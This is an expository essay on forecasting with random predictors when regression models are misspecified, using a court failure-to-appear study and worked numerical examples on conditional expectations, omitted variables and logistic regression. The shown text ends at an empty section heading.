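# Forecasting with random predictors when the model is only an approximation

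## Background: forecasting a response from predictors

A statistical forecast uses recorded facts to estimate an outcome that nobody has yet observed. Statisticians call the facts predictors (X) and the outcome the response (Y). A forecaster needs a formula that relates the two, and in fields such as criminology hardly anyone believes the formula is exactly right. One school of statisticians accepts this and seeks only the best approximation to the true relation that a formula of the chosen kind can give. They treat each case, predictors and response together, as a random draw from a probability distribution. They claim that a forecaster often cannot know how good the approximation is, but that accurate forecasts are still possible.

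### The vocabulary, with one defendant

After an arraignment, the hearing at which a court presents the charges, a judge may release a defendant and order her to return on a later date. In *Using Regression Kernels to Forecast A Failure to Appear in Court*, Berk, Bleich and colleagues (2018; first circulated in 2014) set out to forecast whether such defendants would return in a large metropolitan area, where about 40% of the people due in court failed to appear. Let Y be 1 if the defendant fails to appear and 0 if she appears. The predictors are information the court already has, such as her age, her earlier arrests and the present charges.

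The sample is the set of cases whose outcomes the court already knows. The population is the larger set of cases that the sample represents, including future ones, and an expectation is an average over the population. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of every 100 defendants in the population who have missed one earlier hearing also miss the next one. The expectation of Y for that group is 0.40, because the average of ones and zeros is the share of ones.

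A loss function measures how bad a forecast was. Squared-error loss is (Y − f)², where f is the forecast. If the forecaster says 0.30 for everyone in this group, the loss is 0.49 for each defendant who stays away and 0.09 for each who comes, which averages to 0.4 × 0.49 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.25. A forecast of 0.40 reduces the average to 0.24, the lowest that any single number can achieve. In general, the best forecast for a group under squared-error loss is the expectation of Y in that group. The remaining loss of 0.24 arises because some people with this record come to court and others do not, and the record alone is not enough to predict which will.

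A regression model is a family of formulas with adjustable numbers. The simplest is a straight line. If x is the number of earlier missed hearings, the line 0.25 + 0.15x forecasts 0.25 for a defendant with none, 0.40 with one and 0.55 with two. With six it gives 1.15, which is impossible because a share cannot exceed 1. Logistic regression, the conventional tool in criminal justice, bends the line so that forecasts stay between 0 and 1, but the analyst still chooses the shape of the curve. Fitting a model means finding values for the adjustable numbers that make the loss small in the sample. Statisticians call a model misspecified when no values of those numbers reproduce the true response surface, which is the expectation of Y at each value of the predictors.

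A flexible enough model can fit a sample almost perfectly because it also fits the sample's chance features. Analysts therefore fit the model on one part of the data, the training data, and measure its accuracy on another part that they didn't use for fitting. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, recalls doing this in a project to forecast Los Angeles ozone levels for the US Environmental Protection Agency. He had seven years of readings on more than 450 weather variables, and used the first five years for fitting and the last two for testing. The final formula raised too many false alarms, and the project failed. In the court study, Berk and colleagues used one part of their data for fitting, a second for choosing among the fitted models, and a third, the test set, for measuring the chosen model's accuracy. Only the test set is held-out data in the strict sense, because a model chosen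 for its performance on a given set of cases will tend to look better on those cases than it is.

### The argument of 2014

Before they forecast anything, Berk and colleagues explain what they think a forecast estimates. They reject the conventional regression practice of treating the predictors as fixed at the values in the data.

1. Forecasts are for new cases, and new cases bring predictor values of their own. The forecaster must therefore treat the predictors as random.
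2. The data are draws from a joint probability distribution, P. It has definite expectations, variances and covariances, so it can serve as the population.
3. The variables on record are usually only some of the variables in that distribution. Nothing in the distribution determines which one should be the response, which should be predictors, or what form of function should connect them. The researcher decides.
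4. It is therefore very difficult to make a convincing case that any model built from these variables is correct. The proper target is usually an approximation to the true response surface, and the fidelity of that approximation is unknown.
5. This creates no special problem for forecasting, where the goal is the most accurate forecasts possible with the data on hand.

The steps differ in kind, and they do not all need the same sort of support.

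Step 1 combines a definition of "fixed" predictors with an observation about defendants. Berk, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Working with Misspecified Regression Models*, illustrate the definition with ages. If the ages in the data are 24, 25, 30, 31, 32 and 35 and the analyst treats them as fixed, the results strictly do not extend to a 26-year-old, even if the true relation is a straight line. The observation is that defendants arrive with ages and records that no researcher set. Berk and colleagues call this a defining feature of all forecasting. That is true for courts but a little strong as a general claim, because an engineer who will run a furnace tomorrow at one of three temperatures tested last week is forecasting with fixed predictors.

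Calling P the population is a definition and can't be refuted, but forecasting relies heavily on the empirical claim that the same P produced last year's cases and will produce next year's. The court paper openly proceeds "as if" there were such a distribution, and describes it as a summary of the social processes that brought cases to arraignment in that area in roughly those years. *Working with Misspecified Regression Models* names the independence of observations as the approach's only stringent assumption. Even that assumption is somewhat doubtful for court records, since the same person can appear in more than one case.

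Step 3 is the least carefully worded. The researcher does choose the response and predictors, and could equally well use the same P to predict a defendant's age from her missed hearings. But once the researcher has chosen X and Y, P determines the expectation of Y at every value of X. *Assumption Lean Regression* (Berk, Buja and colleagues, 2021) therefore defines the true response surface as a feature of P. The analyst sees only a finite sample from P, which does not specify the formula for that surface.

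Missing variables raise a separate difficulty. Suppose the file does not record whether a defendant can get to the courthouse. The surface for the recorded predictors is still real, but it differs from the surface that would also take transport into account. A fitted model can therefore fall short in two ways, by missing the surface for the recorded predictors and by lacking the predictors that would define a better one. The 2014 passage uses the word "true" for both. The claim that important variables are missing is empirical, and it is easy to accept in the court study because the files contained almost nothing on transport, child care or work obligations.

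The conclusion in step 4 is an inference, and it is more modest than it looks. The model may still be right even though nobody can show that it is, and the argument does not need it to be wrong. If the true surface is a straight line, the best straight-line approximation is the true surface, so an analyst who aims at the approximation loses nothing. "Unknown fidelity" is an extra claim about what analysts can find out, and whether it is true depends on the case. With one predictor that takes three values and a hundred thousand defendants on file, anyone could compute the average response at each value and see how far off the line was, but nobody could do this kind of check with a few hundred cases and forty-one predictors, the number in the court study.

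Step 5 depends on the passage's unstated premise that the forecaster can measure accuracy on cases like the ones to come. Held-out data make this possible without knowledge of the true surface, because the forecaster only has to compare forecasts with outcomes. But "the most accurate forecasts possible" may still be poor. One conventional model in the same study did hardly better than always forecasting that the defendant will appear. The reassurance also concerns averages over P. *Assumption Lean Regression* makes clear that for defendants with one particular record, a misspecified model may be off by the same amount no matter how large the sample is.

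### Where the ideas came from

The 2014 argument draws on decades of earlier work. In 1967 the statistician Peter Huber gave conditions under which a maximum-likelihood estimate, the parameter value that makes the observed data most probable, settles on a definite limit as the sample grows, even if the model is wrong. The econometrician Halbert White studied the fitting of lines to unknown curves in *Using Least Squares to Approximate Unknown Regression Functions* (1980). His *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982) showed that the standard significance tests fail under a wrong model and supplied more general ones. It credits Huber and, independently, another Berk (not the Richard Berk of the court paper) with first studying maximum likelihood under a wrong model. Cosma Shalizi, reviewing White's later book on the subject, says that the aim is now for an estimate to converge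 to the best approximation to the truth, rather than to the truth itself. Rick Wicklin, in SAS's *Did George Box say, "All models are wrong, but some are useful"?* (2025), traces the first half of Box's slogan to a 1976 article and the whole of it to a 1978 conference paper. David Cox replied in 1995 that the remark was not much help, since the word "model" already implies simplification. In 2001 Breiman divided statisticians into a large majority who assume a model of how the data arise and a minority, 2% by his estimate, who treat the mechanism as unknown and judge a method by its predictive accuracy. He found that the minority's theory assumes only that the data are independent draws from an unknown distribution, which is also the court paper's starting point. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, which they dedicated to White, worked out what follows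 for linear regression when the predictors are random. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) extended the theory to regression of any type, and both parts reached print in 2019. Berk, Brown and colleagues (2014), in *Misspecified Mean Function Regression*, made the case to social scientists and openly gave up the goal of getting the model right.

### Forecasting, explanation and cause

That goal is easier to give up for some purposes than for others. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, defines explanatory modelling as using statistical models to test causal explanations, and predictive modelling as using them to predict new or future observations. Her definition of prediction includes forecasting a series over time. A third activity, description, summarises the data compactly without testing causes or making predictions. Explanatory modellers want the fitted function to match the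 causal one as closely as possible, whereas predictive modellers will accept some distortion if it improves the forecasts. Shmueli shows that a "wrong" model can sometimes predict better than the correct one. Researchers often assume that a model which explains well must also predict well, and seldom check. In a review she cites of 1,072 articles published in two leading information-systems journals from 1990 to 2006, 52 empirical papers made predictive claims, and seven of those carried out proper predictive modelling or testing.

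Breiman saw prediction and explanation as closer together. He took predictive accuracy to be a measure of how well a model imitates nature, and advised aiming for accuracy first and trying to understand it afterwards. But one of his own observations weakens the case for drawing explanations from accurate models. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five predictors out of thirty for a linear regression. Many of the resulting models will generally have errors within 1% of the lowest, and each gives a different account of which variables matter. A forecaster can use any of these models, but someone who wants to know why defendants miss hearings learns little from them.

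Answering a causal question requires even more. "Will this defendant appear?" is a forecasting question, while "Would a written reminder make her more likely to appear?" is a causal one, because it concerns what would happen if the court acted differently. Suppose clerks had sent reminders to whichever defendants they thought needed them. According to *Assumption Lean Regression*, an analyst estimating the effect from the files would need a correct model either of how appearance depends on the reminder and everything else relevant, or of who received a reminder. A best approximation to either model would not be enough. If the clerks had instead tossed a coin for each defendant, the difficulty would largely disappear, because random assignment lets the analyst recover the average effect of the reminder even when the rest of the regression model is badly wrong.

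Without such an experiment, a whole literature can fail to answer its question because its conclusions require a correct model. *Misspecified Mean Function Regression* recounts how a committee of the US National Research Council doubted in 1978 that statistical analysis could ever settle whether the death penalty deters murder. Researchers kept fitting regressions, and in 2012 a second committee found that the accumulated studies were not informative about whether capital punishment lowers, raises or has no effect on the homicide rate. It also objected to the strong assumptions behind the studies' definite answers. The studies had no held-out cases that could have settled the question, because nobody observes the homicide rate a state would have had under the opposite law. In contrast, a forecast of whether a defendant will return to court can be checked within a year or two.

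## Random predictors and the joint distribution as the population

The court paper rejects the convention of treating predictors as fixed. *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (Rosset and Tibshirani, 2017) describes this convention as arguably the predominant view of regression, and students meet it in introductory courses. A statistician who follows it imagines repeating the study with exactly the same predictor values and new responses. For the court, this would mean that defendants of the same ages and with the same records came to arraignment year after year, and only their later attendance varied. The convention would suit an engineer's furnace tests, but it is an odd way to describe a courthouse, so people who apply it there need a reason.

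### The case for holding the predictors fixed

Vovk (2024), in *Conditionality principle under unconstrained randomness*, traces the convention of treating predictors as fixed, even when they come from a random sample, to the statistician R. A. Fisher. When a correspondent asked Fisher in 1954 where he had got the idea, he pointed to his 1922 paper. In 1955 he wrote that information about how x is distributed "is irrelevant". David Sprott, later a prominent follower of Fisher, recalled that as a student he wanted to allow for the variation in the predictors, but his professor told him not to. He couldn't find out why until some years later, when he went to London to work with Fisher, who convinced him.

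The reason involves ancillary statistics, which are statistics whose distributions do not depend on the model's parameters. Suppose a laboratory tosses a coin to decide whether to measure something with a precise instrument or a crude one. The toss carries no information about the thing measured. Once the analyst knows that the reading came from the crude instrument, it would be strange to report a margin of error averaged over both. Under the conditionality principle, which *The conditionality principle in high-dimensional regression* (2018) quotes from a 1974 textbook by Cox and Hinkley, the analyst draws conclusions as if the ancillary statistic were fixed at its observed value.

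To apply this to regression, write θ for the adjustable numbers in the model. The probability of a case with predictors x and response y is then

p(y, x; θ) = p(y | x; θ) p(x).

The first factor is the model. The second is the distribution of the predictors, which is unknown but does not contain θ. An analyst who wants to know whether the data favour θ₁ or θ₂ takes the ratio of the two probabilities, called a likelihood ratio:

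p(y, x; θ₁) / p(y, x; θ₂) = p(y | x; θ₁) / p(y | x; θ₂).

The factor p(x) cancels in the ratio of the two candidates' joint probabilities. Suppose the candidates are the lines 0.25 + 0.15x and 0.30 + 0.10x, and a defendant with two earlier missed hearings fails to appear. The probability of this outcome is 0.55 under the first line and 0.50 under the second. If a tenth of all defendants have such a record, the joint probabilities are 0.055 and 0.050. If half of them do, they are 0.275 and 0.250. The ratio is 1.1 either way, so the analyst can ignore how common the record is when comparing the lines.

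The algebra holds for any two members of the family, but the analyst wants to use it to find the true θ, which may not exist. Buja, Brown and colleagues point out in *Models as Approximations I* (2019), the published version of the 2014 paper, that the argument is valid only if p(y | x; θ) describes the actual distribution of the response for some θ. If the true surface is curved and every candidate is a straight line, no candidate is true. The analyst can still look for the line closest to the surface on average, but which line that is depends on how often each value of x occurs, so p(x) matters.

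Holding the predictors fixed also hides a source of uncertainty. Buja and colleagues show this with an example in which Y is exactly x². A sample with x at 0 and 1 gives a fitted line with a slope of 1, and a sample with x at 1 and 2 gives a slope of 3. The slope varies from sample to sample even though x completely determines Y. An analyst who imagined repeating the first study with the same two predictor values would get a slope of 1 every time and conclude that the slope had no uncertainty.

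Under a misspecified model, a 95% confidence interval that treats the predictors as fixed has no guarantee of validity for given predictor values. Buja and colleagues make this point in response to defenders of the fixed-predictor convention, who argue that it seems cautious because an interval valid for every possible set of predictor values must also be valid on average over them. Buja and colleagues accept that implication, but not the assumption that the interval is valid for every set.

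Whether the predictors are treated as fixed or random can matter even when the model is correct. An estimator is inadmissible if another estimator is at least as good for all values of the true parameters and better for some. *The conditionality principle in high-dimensional regression* describes a paradox that Lawrence Brown, later one of Buja's co-authors, published in 1990. In one regression problem, the standard estimator is admissible for every fixed set of predictor values but inadmissible when the predictors are random.

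### What goes wrong in forecasting

A forecaster who does not assume the model is correct cannot treat the predictors as fixed, as an example of Vovk's shows. Suppose y equals x in each of 99 past cases, all with different values of x, and a hundredth case arrives with a new x. If all hundred cases are independent draws from the same distribution, every ordering of them is equally likely. The probability that y differs from x only in the hundredth case is then at most 1 in 100, because the single exception would have to come last. The forecaster can therefore predict that y equals x at any confidence level below 99%.

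Now suppose the forecaster treats all hundred values of x as fixed and assumes nothing about the surface. The response at each x may then follow any distribution. Nobody has observed a response at the new x, so the 99 past cases do not help predict it.

Fisher did not run into this difficulty because he was using a model, which let him use data at one x to learn about another. We need some assumption to connect the old cases with the new one. It can be about the surface, such as that it is straight or at least smooth, or it can be that all the cases come from the same source. The court paper makes no claim about the exact form of the surface, so it relies on the common source.

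The two conventions also imply different sizes of forecasting error. The fixed convention assumes both that the predictor values used for fitting are not random and that forecasts will be made at exactly those values. Rosset and Tibshirani separate these assumptions and regard the second as the critical one to drop in most realistic forecasting problems.

Take least squares, the method that picks the coefficients with the smallest sum of squared errors in the sample. Suppose that the true surface is linear, that the p predictors follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero, that the model has no intercept, and that the noise has variance σ². With n cases, the expected squared error of a forecast is

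- σ²(1 + p/n) for new responses at the old predictor values, and
- σ²(1 + p/(n − p − 1)) for new cases with predictor values of their own.

In both expressions the first σ² is noise, which would remain even if the forecaster knew the true surface, and the rest is estimation error. With 50 cases, 20 predictors and σ² = 1, the two errors are 1.40 and 1.69. The average squared error in the sample used for fitting is expected to be only 0.60. Here are the same quantities for other sample sizes, still with 20 predictors:

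| Cases | Error in the fitting sample | Old predictor values, new responses | New cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | 1.80 | 6.00 |
| 50 | 0.60 | 1.40 | 1.69 |
| 200 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 1.02 |

The choice hardly matters with a thousand cases, but with 25, a forecaster who relied on the fixed-predictor formula would expect less than a third of the actual error on new cases.

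The case of a single predictor shows where the difference comes from. Let S be the sum of the squared predictor values in the sample. The estimated slope has variance σ²/S, so a forecast at x has variance x²σ²/S. Averaged over the sample's own n values of x, this is σ²/n, because their squares add up to S, which cancels the denominator. The x² of a new case is not part of S, so this cancellation does not occur. Suppose there are ten cases, x² averages 1 in the population, and S is 5 in half of all samples and 15 in the other half. The variance then averages σ²(1/5 + 1/15)/2, or 0.133σ², for a new case, compared with 0.1σ² at the old values. The average is higher for a new case because samples in which x varies little raise the variance by more than samples in which it varies a lot reduce it.

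For the general case, Rosset and Tibshirani write the error for new cases as

σ² + B + V + B⁺ + V⁺.

B is the squared bias, the average squared distance between the true surface and the method's average fit for the given predictor values. V is the variance of the fitted function around that average fit. Both are measured at the old predictor values, and B⁺ and V⁺ are the extra bias and variance at new ones. In the example with 50 cases, V is 0.40, V⁺ is 0.29, and both bias terms are zero because the model is correct.

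Their main theorem is that for least squares neither B⁺ nor V⁺ can be negative, whatever the shape of the surface or the distribution of the predictors. The bias grows because least squares fits the surface as closely as it can at the points in the sample and tends to miss by more elsewhere. In simulations with 100 cases, 50 predictors and a surface built from absolute values, the extra bias B⁺ was bigger than B. The Gaussian formula for V⁺ does not require a linear surface, and it worked very well in the simulations with Gaussian predictors. For predictors with many extreme values, the true V⁺ was a good deal higher than the formula's value.

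The theorem assumes that the noise has the same variance at every x. A yes-or-no response generally breaks this assumption, since the variance is 0.19 when the chance of a missed hearing is 0.25, but rises to 0.25 when the chance is 0.50. The theorem therefore strongly suggests that its result holds for court data but does not prove it. The result also does not extend to every method. Ridge regression shrinks the coefficients towards zero, and when it shrinks them heavily, V⁺ is negative, which can make the error for new cases smaller than the error at the old values.

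Breiman and Spector (1992), in *Submodel Selection and Evaluation in Regression. The X-Random Case*, had already found by simulation that the error could be much larger with random predictors than with fixed ones. They used 40 predictors, 60 cases and noise with variance 1, and measured error as the mean squared distance between the fitted and the true surface, multiplied by 60. The error was about 40 with fixed predictors, around 120 with random Gaussian predictors, and above 300 with random predictors from a skewed distribution that produced some extreme values. Under these conditions, leaving predictors out reduced the error. In one set-up, 21 of the 40 predictors affected the response, but the models with the smallest error contained only four to six.

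The convention also affects how analysts judge a model. A standard correction called Mallows' Cp adds 2σ²p/n to the error in the fitting sample. In the example with 50 cases, this raises the error from 0.60 to 1.40, which is correct for the old predictor values but too low for new cases. Rosset and Tibshirani propose a larger correction that gives 1.69 in the same example, though it depends on the model being correct. Breiman and Spector found Cp badly biased when the same data had been used to choose the predictors. They had much better results with cross-validation, in which the analyst leaves out part of the data, fits the model to the rest, forecasts the part left out, and repeats this until every case has been forecast.

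They also discuss which standard is appropriate when nobody has controlled the predictors. Their example is a teacher who gives a first-year class a 40-item questionnaire and uses 39 of the answers to predict the remaining one. If the teacher applies the formula to next year's class, the new students will give new answers to all 40 items, so the error for random predictors is clearly the relevant one.

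In 1986 the statistician Jeff Wu made the case against treating the predictors as random, which requires assuming that the cases are independent draws from one distribution. He asked how often analysts check how their cases were sampled. Procedures that are valid for the given predictor values do not need this assumption. Breiman and Spector called this an argument for a poor standard. For forecasting they are right, because next year's students will differ from this year's whether or not the calculation allows for it. But Wu was also right that treating the predictors as random requires an assumption about where the cases come from.

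### What the population is

In the court paper, Berk and colleagues first treat the joint distribution itself as the population, then add that one can alternatively think of the population as all possible realisations of the variables.

On the first reading, the population is a probability law that assigns a probability to every combination of predictors and response. If 30% of defendants have missed one earlier hearing and 40% of those miss the next, this combination has probability 0.12. On the second reading, the population is an endless collection of cases that the courts and the defendants could have produced, and 12% of them show this combination. Calculations are the same on both readings, but the second requires the reader to accept a vast number of imaginary defendants instead of a mathematical description of a process.

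Sometimes there is an actual population. Suppose a court has 30,000 closed files and a clerk draws 500 of them at random, putting each file back before drawing the next. The population is the set of files, and P gives the share of files with each combination of predictor and response values. The clerk's procedure makes the draws independent and identically distributed. With so many files, not putting them back would make little difference. Berk and Freedman (2001), in *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments*, mean this kind of procedure by random sampling, and they stress how demanding it is. They estimate that drawing such a sample from the US population would cost several billion dollars, since someone would first have to take a census.

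Even with the clerk's careful sample, a forecaster must assume that next year's defendants will come from the same P. Without a clerk, independence and identical distribution also become assumptions about how the world produces cases. "Identically distributed" means that the chance of each kind of case is the same at every draw, throughout the year. The defendants themselves can differ, since P can contain teenagers with long records and pensioners with none. "Independent" means that one case gives no information about the next to anyone who already knows P. Independence does not restrict how the predictors and the response are related within a case, so the approach does not need a correct model.

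### The objection that the population is imaginary

Thirteen years before the court paper, Richard Berk himself sharply criticized this kind of assumption in work with the statistician David Freedman. They were concerned with convenience samples, the data that researchers happen to have. In their example, a researcher wants to know what proportion of the residents of a shelter for abused women would like a restraining order.

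The researcher could treat the current residents as the whole population. The proportion is then a fact about them that is useful for planning the shelter's work but supports no conclusions about anyone else.

A more ambitious researcher could treat the residents as a random sample of everyone who stayed in the area's shelters over the past year. This population exists, but no one sampled it at random, and Berk and Freedman explain why admission to the shelters is unlikely to resemble random sampling. Family violence has seasonal patterns, so the chances of admission change over the year, and shelters differ in whom they accept. Admissions also affect one another, because after trouble with a resident who stayed in contact with her abuser, staff may be reluctant to admit similar women.

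Finally, the researcher could imagine a population of all the residents that the same social processes could have produced. Now the population is invented as well, and its definition is circular because it is whatever population would make the data a random sample. Berk and Freedman conclude that "inferences to imaginary populations are also imaginary". They would accept such a population only if the researcher could specify the social processes and show why they produce the equivalent of a random sample, and they doubt that anyone could do so for the shelter.

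The court paper's second reading, all possible realisations, is very close to this last approach. The paper's first reading requires less imagination but is no easier to verify, because nobody can inspect the probability law either.

Wrongly assuming independence can make the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) much too small. In a simulation by Berk and Freedman, a probation officer cites a person for a violation with probability 0.50 if the previous person was cited, and 0.10 if not. A researcher who sees 17 citations in 100 cases and assumes independence will estimate the rate at 17% with a standard error of 3.8 percentage points. The correct standard error is 5.8 points. In a second version, the officer's decision depends on one of the last four cases, picked at random. The correct standard error is then 6.2 points, but the correlation between neighbouring cases is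 only about 0.12, so the researcher would probably not notice the dependence.

A forecaster can reply by testing the model on new cases, which the shelter researcher cannot do. At the end of the same paper, Berk and Freedman advise researchers to repeat a study instead of asking what would happen in principle if they did. A researcher could use data from one prison to predict which inmates of another will break the rules, and correct forecasts would be strong evidence for the model. Courts soon record who came, so forecasters of court appearances can routinely find out whether their predictions were wrong, even though the population they started with was a fiction.

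This answers the charge of emptiness, but only for claims that someone checks against new cases. The court paper's own test does not quite qualify, because Berk and colleagues divided their cases at random into the three parts, so the test set came from the same courts and years as the training data. Berk and Freedman think such splits give some protection against overfitting but cannot replace replication, because all the data come from one study. Breiman's ozone project came closer to replication, since it kept its last two years of data for testing.

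A successful check also leaves part of the assumption untested. Suppose a court follows 1,000 new defendants and finds that 70% of the forecasts were right. That figure describes those defendants and doesn't depend on an imaginary population. But if the court wants to know how accurate the forecasts will be for the next 1,000, it needs a margin of error. The usual formula gives a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, which is correct only if the cases are independent. If they were as dependent as the citations in the first probation example, the standard error would be about 2.2 points.

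## The conditional expectation as the true response surface

In symbols, the true response surface, or the average response at each value of the predictors, is

μ(x) = E[Y | X = x].

The word "surface" fits the case of two predictors, where one can plot μ with the predictors as horizontal coordinates and the expected response as the height. In *Models as Approximations I*, Buja and colleagues describe μ both as the conditional expectation of Y and as the function of the predictors that comes closest to Y in mean squared error. A short proof shows that these are the same function.

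### Why no other forecast does better

Let f be any forecasting function, and split its error in two:

Y − f(X) = (Y − μ(X)) + (μ(X) − f(X)).

Squaring this gives the two squares plus a cross term, 2(Y − μ(X))(μ(X) − f(X)). Now average over the cases that share one value x. The factor μ(x) − f(x) is the same number for all of them, while Y − μ(x) averages zero because μ(x) is their average response. The cross term therefore averages zero at every x, and so over the whole population, which leaves

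E(Y − f(X))² = E(Y − μ(X))² + E(μ(X) − f(X))².

The first term on the right is the noise, which does not depend on f. The second is the approximation gap, which cannot be negative and is zero only if f equals μ at every predictor value that can occur. The forecast of 0.30 for defendants with one missed hearing had an expected loss of 0.25, of which 0.24 was noise and (0.40 − 0.30)² = 0.01 was the gap.

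The proof needs Y and f(X) to have finite variances, but it assumes nothing about the shape of μ and allows the noise to be larger at some predictor values than at others. In *Assumption Lean Regression*, Berk and colleagues give the example of medical expenses, which may vary more among high-income households because they can afford more discretionary procedures. The proof still holds in this case because the noise averages zero at each income.

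For a yes-or-no response, coded 1 or 0, μ(x) is the probability of a 1.

In the court paper, Berk and colleagues describe their target as "a conditional expectation of the response, not a conditional mean". Many statisticians use the two terms interchangeably, as members of the same group do elsewhere. Berk and colleagues say they separate them here because the data are random variables, so they seem to be distinguishing the population from the cases on file. Suppose the expectation for defendants with one missed hearing is 0.40, and the file has 50 such defendants, 23 of whom missed the next hearing. Their mean is 0.46. Another 50 defendants would produce another mean, typically about seven percentage points from 0.40. An analyst who took 0.46 as the target would see no uncertainty in it, because it is a fact about the file. If nobody on file has a particular record, there is no mean for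 that record, but the expectation exists as long as such defendants can turn up.

### The surface with and without transport

The true surface depends on which predictors the court records. Here is an invented population of 1,000 defendants, with the number in each group who fail to appear:

| Earlier missed hearings | Has transport | No transport | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 of 300 (0.20) | 40 of 100 (0.40) | 100 of 400 (0.25) |
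| 1 | 45 of 150 (0.30) | 75 of 150 (0.50) | 120 of 300 (0.40) |
| 2 | 30 of 75 (0.40) | 135 of 225 (0.60) | 165 of 300 (0.55) |

If the court records only missed hearings, μ is the last column. If it also records transport, the two middle columns form a fuller surface. Both are true conditional expectations, and averaging the fuller surface over transport gives μ. For defendants with two missed hearings, a quarter of whom have transport, the average is 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.55. The weights are the shares with and without transport among defendants with the same number of missed hearings, so they change from row to row.

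One could ask whether the real risk of a defendant with one missed hearing and no transport is 0.40 or 0.50. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, considers the same kind of question about Karl, a student about to sit a statistics examination. One could measure his risk of failing by how often he fails examinations in general, or by how often other students fail statistics. The two figures will usually differ because they rest on different information. Adding detail does not obviously settle the question either. To estimate the risk that a man called Sam will die within a year, one can look at people who match him in age, smoking and diet, but each further detail leaves fewer of them, until only Sam is left.

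Dawid concludes that a risk is always relative to the information behind it. Suppose one weather forecaster uses only past rainfall, another also uses temperature and wind, and both use their information correctly. On days when the first gives a 0.4 chance of rain, the second's forecasts will vary but average 0.4 in the long run. Similarly, the risks of 0.30 and 0.50 among defendants with one missed hearing average 0.40. Even if complete information would make every outcome certain, so that the fullest surface contained only zeros and ones, 0.40 can still be the correct probability for someone who has only the court's file. Dawid sees nothing to gain from speculating about deeper risks that nobody can observe, but thinks forecasters should use any deeper information they have.

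The fuller surface gives better forecasts. In the example, the expected squared error is 0.221 with missed hearings alone and 0.213 with transport as well. The difference of 0.008 is the average squared distance between the two surfaces, which follows from the same decomposition with the fuller surface in place of μ and μ in place of f. A lack of transport raises the probability of failing to appear by 20 percentage points, but the improvement is small because most of the squared error comes from things that neither surface includes.

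Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, prove that extra information never makes the ideal forecast worse on average, and that it leaves the expected loss unchanged only if the forecasts stay the same. The result holds for many losses besides squared error. But it concerns ideal forecasts, and a model fitted to a small sample can do worse with more predictors, as Breiman and Spector found in simulations.

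### Omitted variables and wrong formulas

The line 0.25 + 0.15x passes through every value in the last column of the table. A linear regression on missed hearings alone is therefore a correct model of μ, even though transport matters a good deal and the analyst knows nothing about it. Leaving transport out adds 0.008 to the noise but creates no approximation gap. This holds even if the model describes the noise incorrectly. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2016) point out in *Models as Approximations — Part II* that the slopes of a linear regression are fully meaningful whenever the conditional expectation is linear, whether or not the noise is bell-shaped and equally large everywhere.

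Suppose instead that the last value in the column is 0.45. A straight line through 0.25 and 0.45 gives 0.35 for the middle group, where the correct value is 0.40. No line fits all three groups, so the linear model is wrong, even though the analyst has every variable that μ depends on. A model with a separate number for each group would be correct.

An omitted variable can still change which formula is correct. A straight line fit the original table because the share of defendants without transport rose in equal steps, from 25% to 50% to 75%. If the share had stayed at 50% for the last group, μ would have been 0.25, 0.40 and 0.50. These values do not lie on a straight line, even though the fuller surface would still be linear.

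With logistic regression the difficulty arises even if transport is equally common among defendants with every record. Logistic regression works with the odds, p/(1 − p), and with missed hearings as the only predictor it assumes that each additional one multiplies the odds by the same factor. Stanghellini and Doretti (2018), in *On marginal and conditional parameters in logistic regression models*, study what happens when such a model is correct but the analyst leaves out a yes-or-no predictor. In general, the surface that remains no longer has the logistic form. In this invented example, half the defendants with each record lack transport:

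| Earlier missed hearings | Has transport | No transport | Everyone | Odds for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.036 | 0.25 | 0.143 | 1 to 6 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 3 to 7 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1 to 1 |

Within each transport group, every additional missed hearing triples the odds. When the groups are combined, the first missed hearing multiplies the odds by 2.57 and the second by 2.33. A logistic regression on missed hearings alone is misspecified because it uses the same multiplier for each missed hearing. One that also included transport would be correct. A model with a separate number for each record would again reproduce μ exactly. Omitting transport changed the shape of the surface, but the approximation gap arises because the logistic formula doesn't fit the new shape.

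### What the 2014 argument runs together

The court paper concludes that a model can usually only approximate the "true" response surface, without separating these two problems. Berk and colleagues also call their conventional logistic regression "badly misspecified" on both grounds, and warn that interpreting its fitted values as conventional probabilities can be misleading.

If "true" refers to μ, the unknown functional form supports their conclusion, but missing variables support it only when they change the shape of the surface in a way the model cannot represent. The 0.40 in the first table is a valid probability for a defendant with one missed hearing, even though information on transport is missing. If "true" refers to the fuller surface, missing variables alone support the conclusion, and even exact knowledge of μ would be an approximation.

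If the only problem is the missing information on transport, the forecasts are right on average for each group of defendants with the same record. They are too low for defendants without transport and too high for the rest, but the court cannot tell these defendants apart without asking how they plan to get to the hearing. If the formula is wrong, the forecasts are wrong on average for groups the court can identify, such as defendants with two missed hearings. A more flexible model may correct this with the data already on file.

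Berk and colleagues suggest that flexible methods can also help when relevant variables are missing, in the hope that the recorded variables will partly stand in for them. This can work, but μ already includes everything the recorded predictors can contribute in this way. In the first table, each additional missed hearing adds 0.10 to the probability of failing to appear among defendants with the same access to transport. The slope of μ is 0.15 because defendants with more missed hearings are also less likely to have transport. No method that uses only missed hearings, however flexible, can bring the expected loss below 0.221. At least under squared error, the ideal forecast under the paper's goal of "the most accurate forecasts possible with the data on hand" is therefore exactly μ for the recorded predictors.

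That slope would be a poor guide to policy. If a clerk deleted a missed hearing from a defendant's record, the forecast would fall by 15 percentage points, but the defendant would be no more likely to come to court. The fuller surface also doesn't show that free transport would reduce failures to appear by 20 points. Defendants without transport might also have less predictable working hours, which free transport would not change. Both surfaces describe which defendants miss court under present arrangements. Berk and colleagues stress that calling some variables predictors and another the response implies nothing about causation.

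### Other losses have other targets

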